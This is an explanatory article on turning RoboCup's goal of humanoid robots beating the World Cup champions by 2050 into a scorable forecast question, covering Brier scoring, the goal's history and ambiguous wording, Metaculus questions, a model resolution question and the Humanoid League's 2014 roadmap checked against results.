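# Using dated AI milestones as forecasting targets: the RoboCup 2050 goal

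## What a dated AI milestone is, and what RoboCup set out to do

RoboCup is a yearly international robotics competition, best known for its soccer tournaments between teams of autonomous robots. Researchers in Japan started the initiative in 1993, and the first tournament took place in Nagoya in 1997. The organisers' long-term aim, usually called the 2050 goal, is for a team of humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by about 2050, under the rules of FIFA, soccer's world governing body. Humanoid robots have two legs, two arms and a head, in roughly human proportions.

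The 2050 goal is a dated milestone, meaning a stated achievement with a deadline and a test that can show it was missed. If no robot team has beaten the champions by the end of 2050, RoboCup's goal will clearly have failed. Most ambitions in artificial intelligence have no such test. For example, "Robots will one day move as well as people" has no deadline, so no observation could count against it. Having a clear test makes the RoboCup goal attractive to people who want to forecast progress in AI and robotics, although the founders didn't write it for them and it needs a fair amount of work before they can use it.

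### Goals, forecasts and benchmarks

A goal is something that people commit to attempting. A forecast is a probability, or a spread of probabilities over dates, that someone gives to a defined event. A benchmark is a measurement that researchers repeat under the same conditions to compare results from year to year. People can easily mistake a goal for a forecast when it has a year in it. For example, President Kennedy's 1961 commitment to land an American on the Moon within the decade set a goal without estimating the probability of reaching it.

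RoboCup's founders thought of soccer as both a goal and a benchmark. In RoboCup's statement of purpose, *Objective*, soccer is a "landmark project" modelled on Apollo: winning the match would do little for the economy directly, but the target is hard enough to require a series of technical breakthroughs and appealing enough to keep people working on it. Soccer is also a "standard problem", a shared task on which researchers can compare algorithms and designs, as they had long done with computer chess. Neither role involves a probability. RoboCup even concedes that the goal "may sound overly ambitious", which would be a strange thing to write about one's own prediction.

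In interviews, roboticists have come closer to forecasting. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and then RoboCup's president, called the goal "certainly plausible" in the BBC's *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?* (2021), but said he wouldn't bet too much on it or too much against it. Shortly before the 2014 World Cup, Daniel Lee, head of a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, guessed in Smithsonian magazine's *RoboCup* that "maybe in 20 years" a robot team could play the best human sides. Both remarks are reasonable in an interview but too vague to be marked right or wrong. Stone's, for example, fits either a 20% or a 70% chance.

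### How to score a probability

A forecast question needs an event that two honest people would judge the same way. The question's resolution criteria are the written conditions for answering it yes or no, and the resolver is the person or body that applies them. The forecaster estimates the probability that the event will happen by a certain date, or spreads the probability over many dates and leaves some for "never".

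The standard measure of how the forecaster did is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better: a perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong direction scores 1. Over several questions one takes the average. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every number, so it is worth checking which version somebody used before comparing scores.)

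Suppose that in 2025 two people forecast whether two full teams of eleven humanoid robots would play each other at RoboCup 2026. One gave it 80% and the other 30%. The match took place on 5 July 2026 in Incheon, South Korea, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). The first forecaster therefore scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If there had been no match, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

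The squaring has a purpose. If the real chance of the event is q, a forecaster who reports p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right depends only on the world, and the first is smallest when p equals q. So forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe, without exaggerating in either direction.

The same formula shows why it is hard to compare forecasters on distant milestones. Suppose the true chance of a robot victory by 2050 is 3%. A forecaster who gives 10% does worse than one who gives 3%, but only by (0.10 − 0.03)² = 0.0049 on average, and there will be just one outcome to score. If the robots don't win, the two score 0.01 and 0.0009, which is little evidence of who had the better judgement. Telling them apart would take many questions of this kind. Forecasters therefore add proxy questions, which resolve soon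 and whose answers bear on the distant one.

### From "On Seeing Robots" to Nagoya

Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, raised the idea of soccer-playing robots in a 1992 paper, "On Seeing Robots". He thought soccer would force researchers to deal with things robots did badly, such as cooperating or working out where a ball was going. His group later built soccer robots in a project named Dynamo.

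Separately, a group of Japanese researchers held a workshop in Tokyo in October 1992 to look for grand challenges for AI. They settled on soccer. According to RoboCup's own history, they studied the technical feasibility, social impact and finances, drafted rules and built prototypes before deciding that the project was worth doing. In June 1993 a group that included Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano decided to launch a Robot J-League, named after Japan's new professional soccer league. Within a month so many researchers abroad had asked to take part that the group renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative, or RoboCup. In August 1995 the organisers announced the first tournament, two years ahead, to give teams time to build robots and find money. They held a trial event in Osaka in November 1996 with eight simulation teams.

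The tournament ran in Nagoya in August 1997, alongside a large AI conference, and drew over 5,000 spectators. The number of teams is hard to establish. Noda, Suzuki and colleagues (1998), in *RoboCup-97*, counted ten teams with real robots and 29 in simulation. Asada and Mayer (2006), in *Past years and next 10 years of RoboCup and RoboCupSoccer Humanoid league*, gave a total of 42, next to a breakdown by league that adds up to 47. The exact number matters little, but these figures come from the event's own organisers, and a match that settles a fifty-year-old question will need better records.

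Three months before the first RoboCup tournament, in Nagoya, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and RoboCup's founders presented soccer as the next problem after chess. *RoboCup*, a paper by Kitano, Asada and colleagues in the volume on the tournament, listed five differences between the games. A soccer field keeps changing while a program chooses a move, whereas a chess position stays fixed. Soccer players all act at once in real time instead of taking turns. Each player sees only part of the field, while chess players see the whole board. A robot has to find the ball in camera images, but a chess program receives the position as symbols. A soccer team also has to coordinate many separate decision-makers, rather than having one program make every move.

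The founders also wrote that chess worked well as a standard problem largely because progress was clearly defined, with ratings that measured a program's strength. Robot soccer teams have no rating on a scale shared with human professionals, which makes their progress harder to forecast.

### Where the date came from

RoboCup's current official goal is for "a team of fully autonomous humanoid robot soccer players" to beat "the winner of the most recent World Cup" at soccer by "the middle of the 21st century". The game must comply with the official FIFA rules. "Fully autonomous" means that no human controls the robots during the match.

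The founders' writing from the time doesn't support the common account that they announced the 2050 goal in Nagoya in 1997. Smithsonian magazine gives that account, and RoboCup's own 2026 announcement also dates the challenge to that year. But Kitano and colleagues, in a paper that refers to the Nagoya tournament in the past tense, set no deadline. They gave the ultimate goal as a robot team "which beats Brazil world cup team" and expected it to take decades of effort, "if not centuries". They thought a team of humanoids was impossible with the technology they had, and left humanoids to a demonstration track. In *The RoboCup Physical Agent Challenge*, dated a month after the tournament, Asada, Stone and colleagues (1997) predicted only that some of the long-term challenges would take "a few decades to meet".

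The deadline most likely dates from 1998, when Kitano and Asada wrote a paper proposing a RoboCup humanoid challenge. *RoboCup-2000*, an overview of the fourth tournament, describes the challenge as beating the best human team "by the year 2050", so the deadline was certainly in circulation by then. Within about three years, an open-ended ambition that might have taken centuries had become a commitment with a date, and no robot result from those years obviously explains the change.

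RoboCup justifies its 50-year timeline by historical analogy. In its statement of purpose, RoboCup says it took "only 50 years" to get from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to the Apollo Moon landing, and the same time to get from the first digital computer to Deep Blue. The Q&A in RoboCup's *Media* section adds the path from the structure of DNA (1953) to the human genome sequence (2001) and concludes that "50 years is enough".

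The analogy is a weak argument for a forecast. The same list dates the Wrights' flight to 1903 and Apollo 11 to 1969, and that 66-year gap, counted from 1997, would put the deadline at 2063. More seriously, every example starts from a famous success and counts backwards, so the list would never include commercial fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the early 1950s. The analogy is fine, though, as a way of choosing a date for a goal. Fifty years allows time to work out something nobody knows how to do, and students who joined in 1997 might still live to see the match.

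### The leagues, and why the humanoid ones matter most

RoboCup has grown beyond soccer and now has five families of leagues: Soccer, Rescue for disaster response, @Home for household tasks, Industrial for factory and logistics work, and Junior for school students. Within soccer, according to Asada and Mayer, the simulation league and two leagues for small and medium-sized robots started in 1997, a league for four-legged robots in 1999, and the Humanoid League in 2002.

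All of the soccer leagues produce knowledge about teamwork and perception that a robot team would need to beat the human champions. But the 2050 goal requires humanoid robots, and only the humanoid leagues test soccer skills in a humanoid body. The medium-sized robots can have wheels and a pneumatic device that kicks the ball, so their success is little evidence about whether a machine can run, turn and kick on two legs.

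RoboCup's humanoid competitions started at a very basic level. According to Asada and Mayer, the first ones had no matches. The robots, which ranged from 10 centimetres to over two metres tall, walked, took penalty kicks and gave free-style demonstrations. The rules also allowed remote control, which the organisers banned only after 2004.

For years RoboCup had two humanoid leagues. In the Standard Platform League every team used the same model of robot and competed on software, while teams in the Humanoid League designed their own machines. RoboCup merged them into the Humanoid Soccer League (HSL), which first played in 2026. In Robohub's *A history of RoboCup with Manuela Veloso*, Veloso, a roboticist who brought one of the winning teams to Nagoya, says the organisation has also decided to concentrate its international competitions on humanoid soccer, partly because companies now sell suitable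 robots and partly to bring the community back to the 2050 goal. This helps forecasters because more of the yearly results will now bear on whether that goal will be met.

### A second goal for 2050

In 2016 Kitano proposed another goal, to build an AI system capable of scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. By 2021 he was calling this the Nobel Turing Challenge and giving it a target date of 2050. Like RoboCup, it combines a famous human standard, a distant round-number year and the hope that the attempt will produce useful technology along the way.

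A Nobel-worthy discovery by a machine would be considerably harder to judge than a soccer match, which ends with a score. Whether a discovery deserves a Nobel Prize is a matter of opinion until a committee awards one. The committees often wait decades, and they give the science prizes to people. Someone would also have to decide how much of the discovery was the machine's own work.

### What the goal still lacks

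To turn the 2050 goal into a forecast, a forecaster first has to choose a wording and write down what counts as meeting it, because RoboCup has used several versions. The official sentence refers to the middle of the century, the 2026 announcement uses "in the year 2050", and the goal on RoboCup's older Humanoid League page is a team "able to win" against the champions, which might not require a match.

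RoboCup recalls that in 1997 the robots "did not move very well" and had trouble finding the ball. One of the tests that Asada and colleagues set was to move a ball into a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. This starting point gives a sense of how far robots have come, but measuring how far they still have to go requires numbers that also exist for professional players.

To use the 2050 goal as a forecasting target, someone has to state a probability of meeting it and restate that probability on a schedule. RoboCup already has part of the process in place, because each league's technical committee reviews its rules every year and the leagues regularly discuss roadmaps for the next five to ten years. They could include a probability for 2050 in these reviews and discussions.

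Last, the question needs a resolver. The RoboCup Federation is the obvious candidate, since it wrote the goal and knows the robots better than anyone, but it would be judging the success of its own project. Whoever is chosen should be appointed in writing well before there is a result to dispute.

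## Writing the goal as a question with a yes-or-no answer

Nearly every phrase in RoboCup's official one-sentence statement of the 2050 goal can be read in more than one way. People inside the organisation also paraphrase it loosely. In Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002), Hiroaki Kitano, then president of the RoboCup Federation, described the aim as "a team of robots" that can beat the champions by 2050, without mentioning humanoids or FIFA's rules. Peter Stone's later account of Kitano's challenge, in Sony AI's *RoboCup and Its Role in the History and Future of AI*, mentions humanoids but not the rules.

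These omissions could change the result. The wheeled soccer robots described in Eindhoven University of Technology's *The Messi of robot soccer is a tricycle with a fisheye* are also meant to beat the human world champions in 2050. If they did, they would meet Kitano's 2002 version of the goal but not the official one. The official sentence is the most specific version and the one RoboCup endorses, so it is the best starting point for a forecast question.

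### The deadline

Read strictly, "the middle of the 21st century" is the end of 31 December 2050, because the century began on 1 January 2001. Few people read the phrase that strictly, and the usual paraphrases give other deadlines. AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) uses "by 2050", which could mean the start of that year or the end of it. *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (2023), a survey of people involved in RoboCup, describes the robots challenging the champions "in 2050", which taken literally would exclude a victory in 2047. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus uses "before 2050", so its last qualifying day is 31 December 2049.

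Whether the question closes at the end of 2049 or the end of 2050 could matter more than a year normally would. If the robots are nearly good enough by then, RoboCup will probably want to hold the match in 2050, the year it has been advertising for half a century. A question that closes at the end of 2049 could therefore close before the only serious attempt.

In theScore's *Robots are coming for all of our sports*, Stone says AI researchers have learned to set the dates for such challenges after their own retirement, because the dates are so uncertain. But a forecast question needs a deadline with a specific day and time zone. At 11:59 p.m. UTC on 31 December, it is already 8:59 a.m. on 1 January in Incheon and still 3:59 p.m. on 31 December in Los Angeles.

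### The opponent

The men's World Cup takes place every four years, so counting from 2026, tournaments fall in 2046 and 2050. A robot team's opponent could therefore change between the spring and autumn of 2050. RoboCup's phrase "the winner of the most recent World Cup" handles this well because it identifies exactly one team on any given day.

Some paraphrases lose that advantage. TheScore describes the opponent as the champion of "that year's World Cup", and *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) describes it as the 2050 champion team. Either way, the robots would have to play between the 2050 final and New Year's Eve. The 2022 final was on 18 December, and if the 2050 final were on the same date, the robots would have thirteen days to play the match.

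The official wording still leaves a practical difficulty because RoboCup and the World Cup can overlap. They did in 2026, as the title of DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) suggests. (DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, runs a RoboCup team jointly with the University of Bremen.) If they overlap again in July 2050, the reigning champions will still be the 2046 winners, and they may be busy playing in the World Cup.

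RoboCup also doesn't specify whether the robots must beat the men's or the women's champions. FIFA calls its men's tournament the World Cup and its women's tournament the Women's World Cup, so the goal, read literally, refers to the men's champions. A companion question about the women's champions would be useful because robots would probably beat them first, since elite men run faster and kick harder on average.

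The question can't reasonably require the same eleven players who won the 2046 final, because some of them will have retired by early 2050, more than three years later. But it needs some requirement about who plays. Otherwise, the champions' association could send a youth side to what it regards as an exhibition, and a robot win over that side would resolve the question as yes.

### What counts as humanoid

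FIFA's rules don't help define "humanoid". According to *The human in the loop* (Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2024), they place no restrictions on the size, shape or "actuators" (the motors and other devices that move a robot) of players. RoboCup's own leagues do have restrictions, but these have changed over the years. In the mid-2000s the humanoid rules did not require human-like sensors, and a team whose robot had an all-round camera in its head won the main competition twice in a row.

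Even RoboCup's two former humanoid leagues defined "humanoid" differently. Rossi and colleagues note that the Standard Platform League's small robot, the NAO, didn't meet the Humanoid League's restrictions on sensors and body proportions. The Humanoid League required two arms, two legs and one head, and limited the dimensions of some body parts. It allowed cameras, force sensors and inertial sensors, which detect acceleration and rotation.

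A rule limiting the robots' sensors has to compare them with human senses. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025), which reports on a winning team at RoboCup 2024, describes a rule that allowed only sensors with "biological analogs" and excluded magnetometers, which work like a compass. But migrating birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field and bats navigate by sonar, so that wording could allow both magnetometers and sonar. Rossi and colleagues give the comparison with human senses as the Humanoid League's reason for banning lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

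The question also needs a numerical limit on the robots' size. The largest class in the 2016 Humanoid League was for robots 130 to 180 centimetres tall, according to *RoboCup 2016 Humanoid TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018). A 180-centimetre limit would make the robots' goalkeeper shorter than most professional ones. The new Humanoid Soccer League sorts robots into divisions by size and weight, as *B-Human '26* (2026) explains, but these divisions are designed for matches between robots and don't determine what would be fair against people.

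### Autonomy, coaching and substitutions

Full autonomy rules out a person controlling the robots with a joystick, but it doesn't specify what a coach may do. An old RoboCup rulebook for the Standard Platform League let robots communicate only with each other and with the GameController, a program that relays the referee's decisions.

Human coaches shout instructions, talk to the team at half-time and choose the substitutes, and it would be odd to forbid robots' coaches to do the same. But a robot can take in far more from its coach than a person can. RoboCup's wheeled Middle Size League has let people coach robots by voice, gesture and QR codes held up to them, according to Rossi and colleagues. A single large QR code can hold nearly 3,000 characters, enough for a detailed new set of tactics, and installing new software at half-time would give the robots even more information.

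A computer beside the field could also control all the robots, with no human involved. But RoboCup's phrase "a team of fully autonomous humanoid robot soccer players" suggests that each robot should make its own decisions, so its computer should be on board.

Substitutions matter because robots break down. *B-Human '26* describes software that has to work with anything from one to eleven robots, since a robot may be off the field, for example because of a time penalty. Under FIFA's rules a match can't continue once a team has fewer than seven players, so a robot team that had used all its substitutes could keep playing after losing four more robots but not five. Official competitions usually allow five substitutions, but in a friendly the teams can agree on more, and a robot team could then replace all its players at half-time with freshly charged ones.

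### Rules written for people

The "official rules of FIFA" are in practice the Laws of the Game, which a separate body, the International Football Association Board, writes and revises each year. The question therefore has to specify an edition, and the natural choice is the one in force on the day of the match. Some of the Laws will need interpreting. The restrictions on electronic equipment that players may wear or use, for example, make little sense for a player that is itself electronic.

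A larger risk is that organisers change the rules and still call the match compliant. A note in RoboCup's 2023/24 humanoid rules, which are adapted from FIFA's, allows changes to the size of the field, ball and goals, the length of the match and the number of substitutes, provided the principles of the Laws remain. The note is for regional matches, but someone could still cite it after robots had won a twenty-minute game on a small pitch.

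RoboCup already tracks such changes. In its humanoid rulebook, RoboCup (2017) marked FIFA rules that the league did not yet apply as "suspended" and temporary RoboCup rules as "new". For the final match, no rules should carry either mark apart from the agreed limits on robots. In RoboCup's *Rulebook MSL2021 v22.0* (2021), for the Middle Size League, RoboCup's changes override FIFA's Laws, and the competition rules override both. A question about the 2050 goal needs the opposite default, in which the Laws apply unless the question lists an exception.

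### One match or several

RoboCup asks for "a soccer game", so one win is enough. This makes the goal easier than it may sound, because soccer has few goals and the weaker team often gets lucky. Suppose the robots have a probability w of winning any single match. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that matches are independent and never end in a draw. Then

- the chance of winning one match is w;
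- the chance of winning at least one of n matches is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ;
- the chance of winning a best-of-three series is 3w² − 2w³.

If the robots' chance of winning a single match, w, is 20%, they have a 67% chance of winning at least once in five attempts and a 10% chance of winning a best-of-three series. The same robots could therefore be likely or unlikely to succeed depending on the match format, which RoboCup's goal doesn't specify.

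In chess, beating the world champion in a game and beating him in a match were separate milestones. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the six-game match. It won a match against him 15 months later.

The RoboCup question should take the goal literally and count a single win. But the organisers should have to announce each attempt in advance. Otherwise somebody could search through years of training games for one that the champions happened to lose.

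### The invincible goalkeeper and the ball cannon

Even with all of these phrases settled, robots might win in a way that hardly anyone would accept as soccer. Rossi and colleagues describe one robot that fills the goalmouth and can't be beaten, and another that loads the ball into a cannon and fires it at the corner of the net. They think nobody "would be particularly impressed" by either.

The word "humanoid" excludes the goal-shaped robot and probably the cannon. It does less to exclude a robot with normal proportions whose legs can kick with the force of a cannon. Rossi and colleagues ask whether the game is still soccer if one player runs twice as fast as everyone else, if a player can score without passing, or if a single program controls the whole team.

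In *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) proposed restrictions to deal with such cases. As Rossi and colleagues summarise them, no robot should be too fast, strong or precise to count as human-like. Teammates should differ at least somewhat in their abilities and communicate only through sounds that people can hear. A robot coach should be in a similar position to a human coach.

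Rossi and colleagues, who include Stone, describe their paper as a revision and extension of that work. They propose that robots form a network through sound, sharing what each can see and hear nearby. The sounds needn't be speech, but they should be within human hearing and shouldn't cause the opponents discomfort. Robots could meet these conditions and still exchange positions in rapid chirps that people would hear but not understand. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that if robots don't use speech, human players can't infer their intentions and may be less willing to play them.

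Much of the extension concerns safety. A Middle Size League robot can weigh 40 kilograms and move at 4 metres per second, giving it a momentum of 160 kg·m/s. If a collision stops it in a hundredth of a second, the average force is 160 / 0.01 = 16,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.6-tonne car. An 80-kilogram humanoid running at 8 metres per second would have four times the momentum. Padding would reduce the force by lengthening the collision, but the champions would want to know these figures before agreeing to a match.

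Robots that are too careful would have the opposite problem. If human players know that a robot will always avoid a collision, they can win the ball by running straight at the robot. Rossi and colleagues doubt that robot design alone can solve this, and suggest that people may have to accept some risk of injury. A forecast question doesn't need a rule about how careful robots should be, because the referee can apply the ordinary rules on fouls, but the problem affects whether a match will ever take place.

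### Do extra limits change the goal?

A reasonable objection to adding a speed limit is that RoboCup's stated goal doesn't mention one, so a forecaster who adds it is forecasting something else. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and nobody limited it to human speed. By the same reasoning, engineers who build better legs than people have should be allowed to benefit from them.

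Rossi and colleagues answer that chess and Go are purely cognitive, so a computer could choose its moves by any means without changing the game, whereas soccer is also a physical contest. I don't think this fully answers the objection, since human teams win partly by being faster and stronger than their opponents. Limiting robots to the level of an average professional would clearly change the goal, but limiting them to the speed of the fastest human ever measured would only exclude advantages that no human team could have, which seems a fair interpretation of "humanoid".

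The effect on the forecast is easy to state. Every win that satisfies the limits would also satisfy the unlimited version, so

P(win within the limits) ≤ P(win)

and the gap between them is the probability that robots win only by having superhuman bodies. Adding a limit to the question can never raise the probability for a given match. If RoboCup adopted the same limit in its own rules, though, the champions might be more willing to play, and the chance of a robot victory could go up.

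The philosophy paper *Will robots ever play sports?* (2016) raises the further doubt that robots that seem to be playing a sport may not really be playing it. No list of physical limits could settle that, and a forecast question shouldn't try to. It should rely on the score and an inspection of the robots, which a resolver can check.

A workable test is to keep a limit only if it clarifies a word already in RoboCup's goal statement and an inspector could measure it. Limits on shape, size, sensors, speed and kicking power pass because they help define "humanoid". A ban on radio also passes, because the goal specifies a team of autonomous players. The proposal that teammates should differ in ability fails, since eleven identical robots could still be humanoid. A limit on precision fails because it would be very hard to measure during a match, and it would also penalise robots for being good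 at soccer.

### What three Metaculus questions ask

Metaculus has three questions close to the 2050 goal. *When will robots win a game of association football (soccer)* (2023) is about the date of a win against professional human players. Another is about whether RoboCup will announce such a win before 2050. *Will an anthropomorphic robot with artificial intelligence win in a football (soccer)* (2024) is about whether a robot will win a penalty shootout against a professional before 2035. The headlines describe quite different events, but the detailed resolution criteria take precedence over them.

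| | Opponent | Robots | Event | Last qualifying day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 2050 goal | World Cup winners | Team of fully autonomous humanoids | Win a game under FIFA rules | 31 December 2050, read strictly |
| Game question | Professional players | Robots | Win a game of soccer | None before the question closes in 2150 |
| Announcement question | Professional players | Robots | RoboCup announces a win | 31 December 2049 |
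| Shootout question | One professional player | One anthropomorphic robot with AI | Win a penalty shootout | 31 December 2034 |

The game question is easier to satisfy than the official goal. A victory over the World Cup winners would count because they are professionals, but so would a victory over a third-division club. The headline also doesn't require the robots to be humanoid or autonomous. A forecaster should therefore give the game question at least as high a probability as the official goal for any date.

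The announcement question has the same easier opponent, but it closes a year before the strict deadline for the 2050 goal and requires RoboCup to make an announcement. If a company's robots beat a professional team and RoboCup announced nothing, the headline condition would not be met. The 55% that Metaculus showed for this question is therefore not an estimate of the chance of meeting the 2050 goal.

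A shootout leaves out most of soccer. The ball starts from a fixed spot, nobody tackles, and the robot has no teammates to coordinate with, so a robot that could barely run might win. The shootout question is still a useful proxy because it resolves 16 years before the official goal and tests kicking and perhaps goalkeeping, but a yes would be weak evidence that robots could play a full match.

### A model question

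One more choice has a large effect on the probability: what happens if nobody plays the match. The official goal requires a win, so the answer should be no, even if the robots look good enough. The forecast then has two parts:

P(yes) = P(match takes place) × P(robots win, given a match)

If a forecaster thinks a match has a 40% chance of happening and the robots would have a 30% chance of winning it, their forecast for the whole question is 12%. A companion question could cover only whether the robots would win a match, and go unscored if none is played. That would separate doubts about the robots from doubts about the champions' willingness to play.

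The numbers in the model question below are choices that its writer could change only before the question opens. The running limit comes from Usain Bolt's top speed, which Rossi and colleagues give as 44.72 km/h. The kicking limit is above the speed of nearly all professional shots.

*Will a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots beat the reigning men's World Cup champions at soccer by the end of 31 December 2050, UTC?*

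1. Event: The robots score more goals than the champions in an eleven-a-side match with two 45-minute halves, plus extra time if both teams agreed to it beforehand. A win on penalties does not count. One victory is enough, provided the organisers publicly announced the match as an attempt on the 2050 goal at least 30 days ahead.
2. Deadline: The referee ends the match no later than 23:59:59 UTC on 31 December 2050.
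3. Opponent: The champions are the senior men's national team that won the most recently completed World Cup on the day of the match. At least eight of their starting eleven have played for that team in a competitive international, not a friendly, within the previous 24 months.
4. Bodies: Each robot has two legs, two arms and one head. It is 150 to 200 centimetres tall, weighs at most 100 kilograms and has an arm span of at most 1.1 times its height. It moves and kicks with its legs and has no other device for launching the ball. It does not run faster than 45 km/h or kick the ball faster than 150 km/h, in testing or in the match, with a 5% allowance for measurement error.
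5. Sensors and communication: Robots may use microphones, visible-light cameras in the head with a combined field of view of at most 210 degrees, and sensors for touch, force, balance and the position of their own joints. They carry all their computers on board. They communicate only by audible sound and visible gesture, with no radio link to anyone.
6. Human involvement: A coach may speak and gesture to the robots and choose substitutes, but may not show them machine-readable codes. Nobody may control a robot or change its software between kick-off and the final whistle. Staff may replace batteries at half-time and repair a robot off the field, and it may return when the referee allows.
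7. Rules: The match follows the Laws of the Game in force that day, on a full-size field, with at most five substitutions per team. Clauses 4 to 6 take precedence where they conflict with the Laws. No other changes apply.
8. Evidence: Within 30 days the organisers publish uncut video of the match, the referee's signed report and measurements of every robot by inspectors who do not belong to either team.
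9. Resolver: A panel of three decides by majority and publishes its reasons by 31 March 2051. The RoboCup Federation appoints one member, FIFA appoints another, and those two choose the third. If either organisation no longer exists or declines, the platform hosting the question fills the place.
10. No match: If no match meeting these conditions takes place by the deadline, the question resolves no, whatever the reason. This includes a refusal by the champions, a cancelled event and a match that the referee abandons.

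## Checking progress against the league's own timetable

In 2014 RoboCup's Humanoid League drew up a timetable with targets for every fifth year from 2015 to 2040. Three of those dates have passed, so a forecaster can compare what the league planned with what it did.

The pressure to plan further ahead came from RoboCup's trustees. At the end of the 2013 tournament they complained that all the leagues were making small improvements instead of breakthroughs, according to Baltes, Sadeghnejad and colleagues (2014), in *RoboCup Humanoid League Rule Developments 2002–2014 and Future Perspectives*. The Humanoid League's technical committee pushed for larger robots and a bigger field the next year. It also set out its long-term targets in RoboCup's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014):

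| Year | Minimum robot height | Field length | Maximum players per team | Minutes per half | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 cm | 10 m | 4 | 10 | Robots |
| 2020 | 60 cm | 20 m | 6 | 20 | Robots |
| 2025 | 80 cm | 30 m | 6 | 25 | Robots |
| 2030 | 100 cm | 50 m | 8 | 30 | An amateur human team |
| 2035 | 120 cm | 70 m | 8 | 35 | Junior champion teams |
| 2040 | 140 cm | 90–120 m | 11 | 45 | Human teams in every game |

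The robots would start playing people in 2030. By 2040 they would play only against people, outdoors on grass and under full FIFA rules, leaving ten years to get good enough to beat the world champions in 2050. The committee also listed technical challenges for each date. In 2025 the robots would jump and head the ball, and in 2035 they would take a "robot shower" to prepare for rain and dirt. One challenge for 2030 is to outrun the president of RoboCup, and its difficulty depends on who is president at the time.

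Most of the entries in the table are rules, so they are limited as evidence of what the robots can do. The committee can lengthen the field before the robots can find their way around it, or keep it short for years after they could have handled a longer one. A missed target therefore shows that the league didn't raise its requirements on time, but it doesn't show whether the robots were ready.

### The league before the timetable

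The committee could draw on twelve years of humanoid competitions when planning. About a dozen teams entered the first one, in Fukuoka, Japan, in 2002. The robots had to balance on one leg, take penalty kicks and give demonstrations. Their abilities differed so much that the organisers used handicaps. A goal by a remote-controlled robot counted half as much as one by an autonomous robot. Teams with a commercial robot received a 20% penalty, because the organisers wanted teams to build their own.

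Few humanoid robots were for sale anyway. Baltes and colleagues put the price of Fujitsu's HOAP robot at about $150,000, and it still needed an external computer to process its camera images. They also recall that in 2003 a Sony representative told researchers the company's Qrio robot would cost about as much as a car, and specified a Ferrari only after people in the audience tried to order one.

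By 2004 all the robots in the competition acted autonomously and did their computing on board, so the organisers dropped the handicaps. The smallest class, KidSize, started two-a-side matches in 2005 and moved to three a side in 2008. TeenSize, the middle class, started two-a-side matches in 2010. AdultSize robots, the tallest, still didn't play matches, because a fall could wreck them and some weighed over 40 kilograms, enough to injure somebody. Instead, a lone striker had to dribble the ball over the halfway line and shoot past a goalkeeper.

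In 2014 KidSize teams went up to four players, and the field grew to 9 by 6 metres, more than twice its previous area. Teams had grown from two players to four in nine years. At that rate they would reach eleven in about 2045, five years after the timetable's date of 2040, so the committee was planning for faster progress than the league had managed so far. Baltes and colleagues, some of whom worked on the timetable, expected eleven-a-side matches in 2050, ten years later than the timetable does.

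In *Humanoid Robots in Soccer*, Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues (2015) estimated that a generation of robots takes three to five years to develop and mature. That left seven to twelve generations before 2050, and only one or two for each five-year step in the timetable.

### How to score it

The committee didn't specify which size class the timetable's targets applied to, and anyone using them to resolve a forecast would run into this gap. In 2014, the league had three size classes with different rules. The committee planned to merge them into one by 2020, but that didn't happen.

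In the scores below, the minimum height applies to the whole league, because the point of raising it was to phase out small robots. For field length, players and minutes, the league gets credit for the highest figure in any of its classes. This is generous, since the class with the largest field often had the smallest teams.

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum height | Target 40 cm, actual 40 cm: met | Target 60 cm, actual 40 cm: missed | Target 80 cm, smaller robots still eligible: missed |
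| Field length | Target 10 m, actual 9 m: missed | Target 20 m, actual 14 m: missed | Target 30 m, actual 14 m: missed |
| Players per team | Target 4, actual 4: met | Target 6, actual 4: missed | Target 6, actual 3 in AdultSize: missed |
| Minutes per half | Target 10, actual 10: met | Target 20, actual 10: missed | Target 25, probably 10: missed |
| Other changes | Artificial grass and white goals: met. Size 5 ball: undecidable | One size class: missed. Throw-ins and substitutions without human help: undecidable | None listed |
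| Technical challenges | Two of five clearly held: missed | No tournament: undecidable | No pass mark: undecidable |

### 2015: nearly right, at short notice

The league came close to its 2015 targets. The rule book for that year's tournament in Hefei, China, RoboCup (2015), has the planned artificial grass and white goals, a 40-centimetre minimum height and four players per KidSize team. Gerndt and colleagues give the match length as two halves of ten minutes. The field was a metre shorter than planned, so a forecast question that specified "10 m" would have resolved no.

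Whether the league met its target for the ball is harder to judge, because it depends on which class the committee had in mind. The committee had planned for a full-sized ball, which is size 5 in FIFA's system. AdultSize robots used a size 5 ball, but TeenSize robots used size 3 and KidSize robots used size 1, a mini ball about 13 centimetres across.

The league clearly held two of the five planned technical challenges, one testing whether robots could stay upright when pushed and the other whether they could kick the ball high. It left out a sprint and a combined throw and strike. A contest for kicking a moving ball into the goal resembles the planned pass-and-strike challenge, so a lenient resolver might count three. The league also added a high jump, although the timetable didn't include jumping until 2025.

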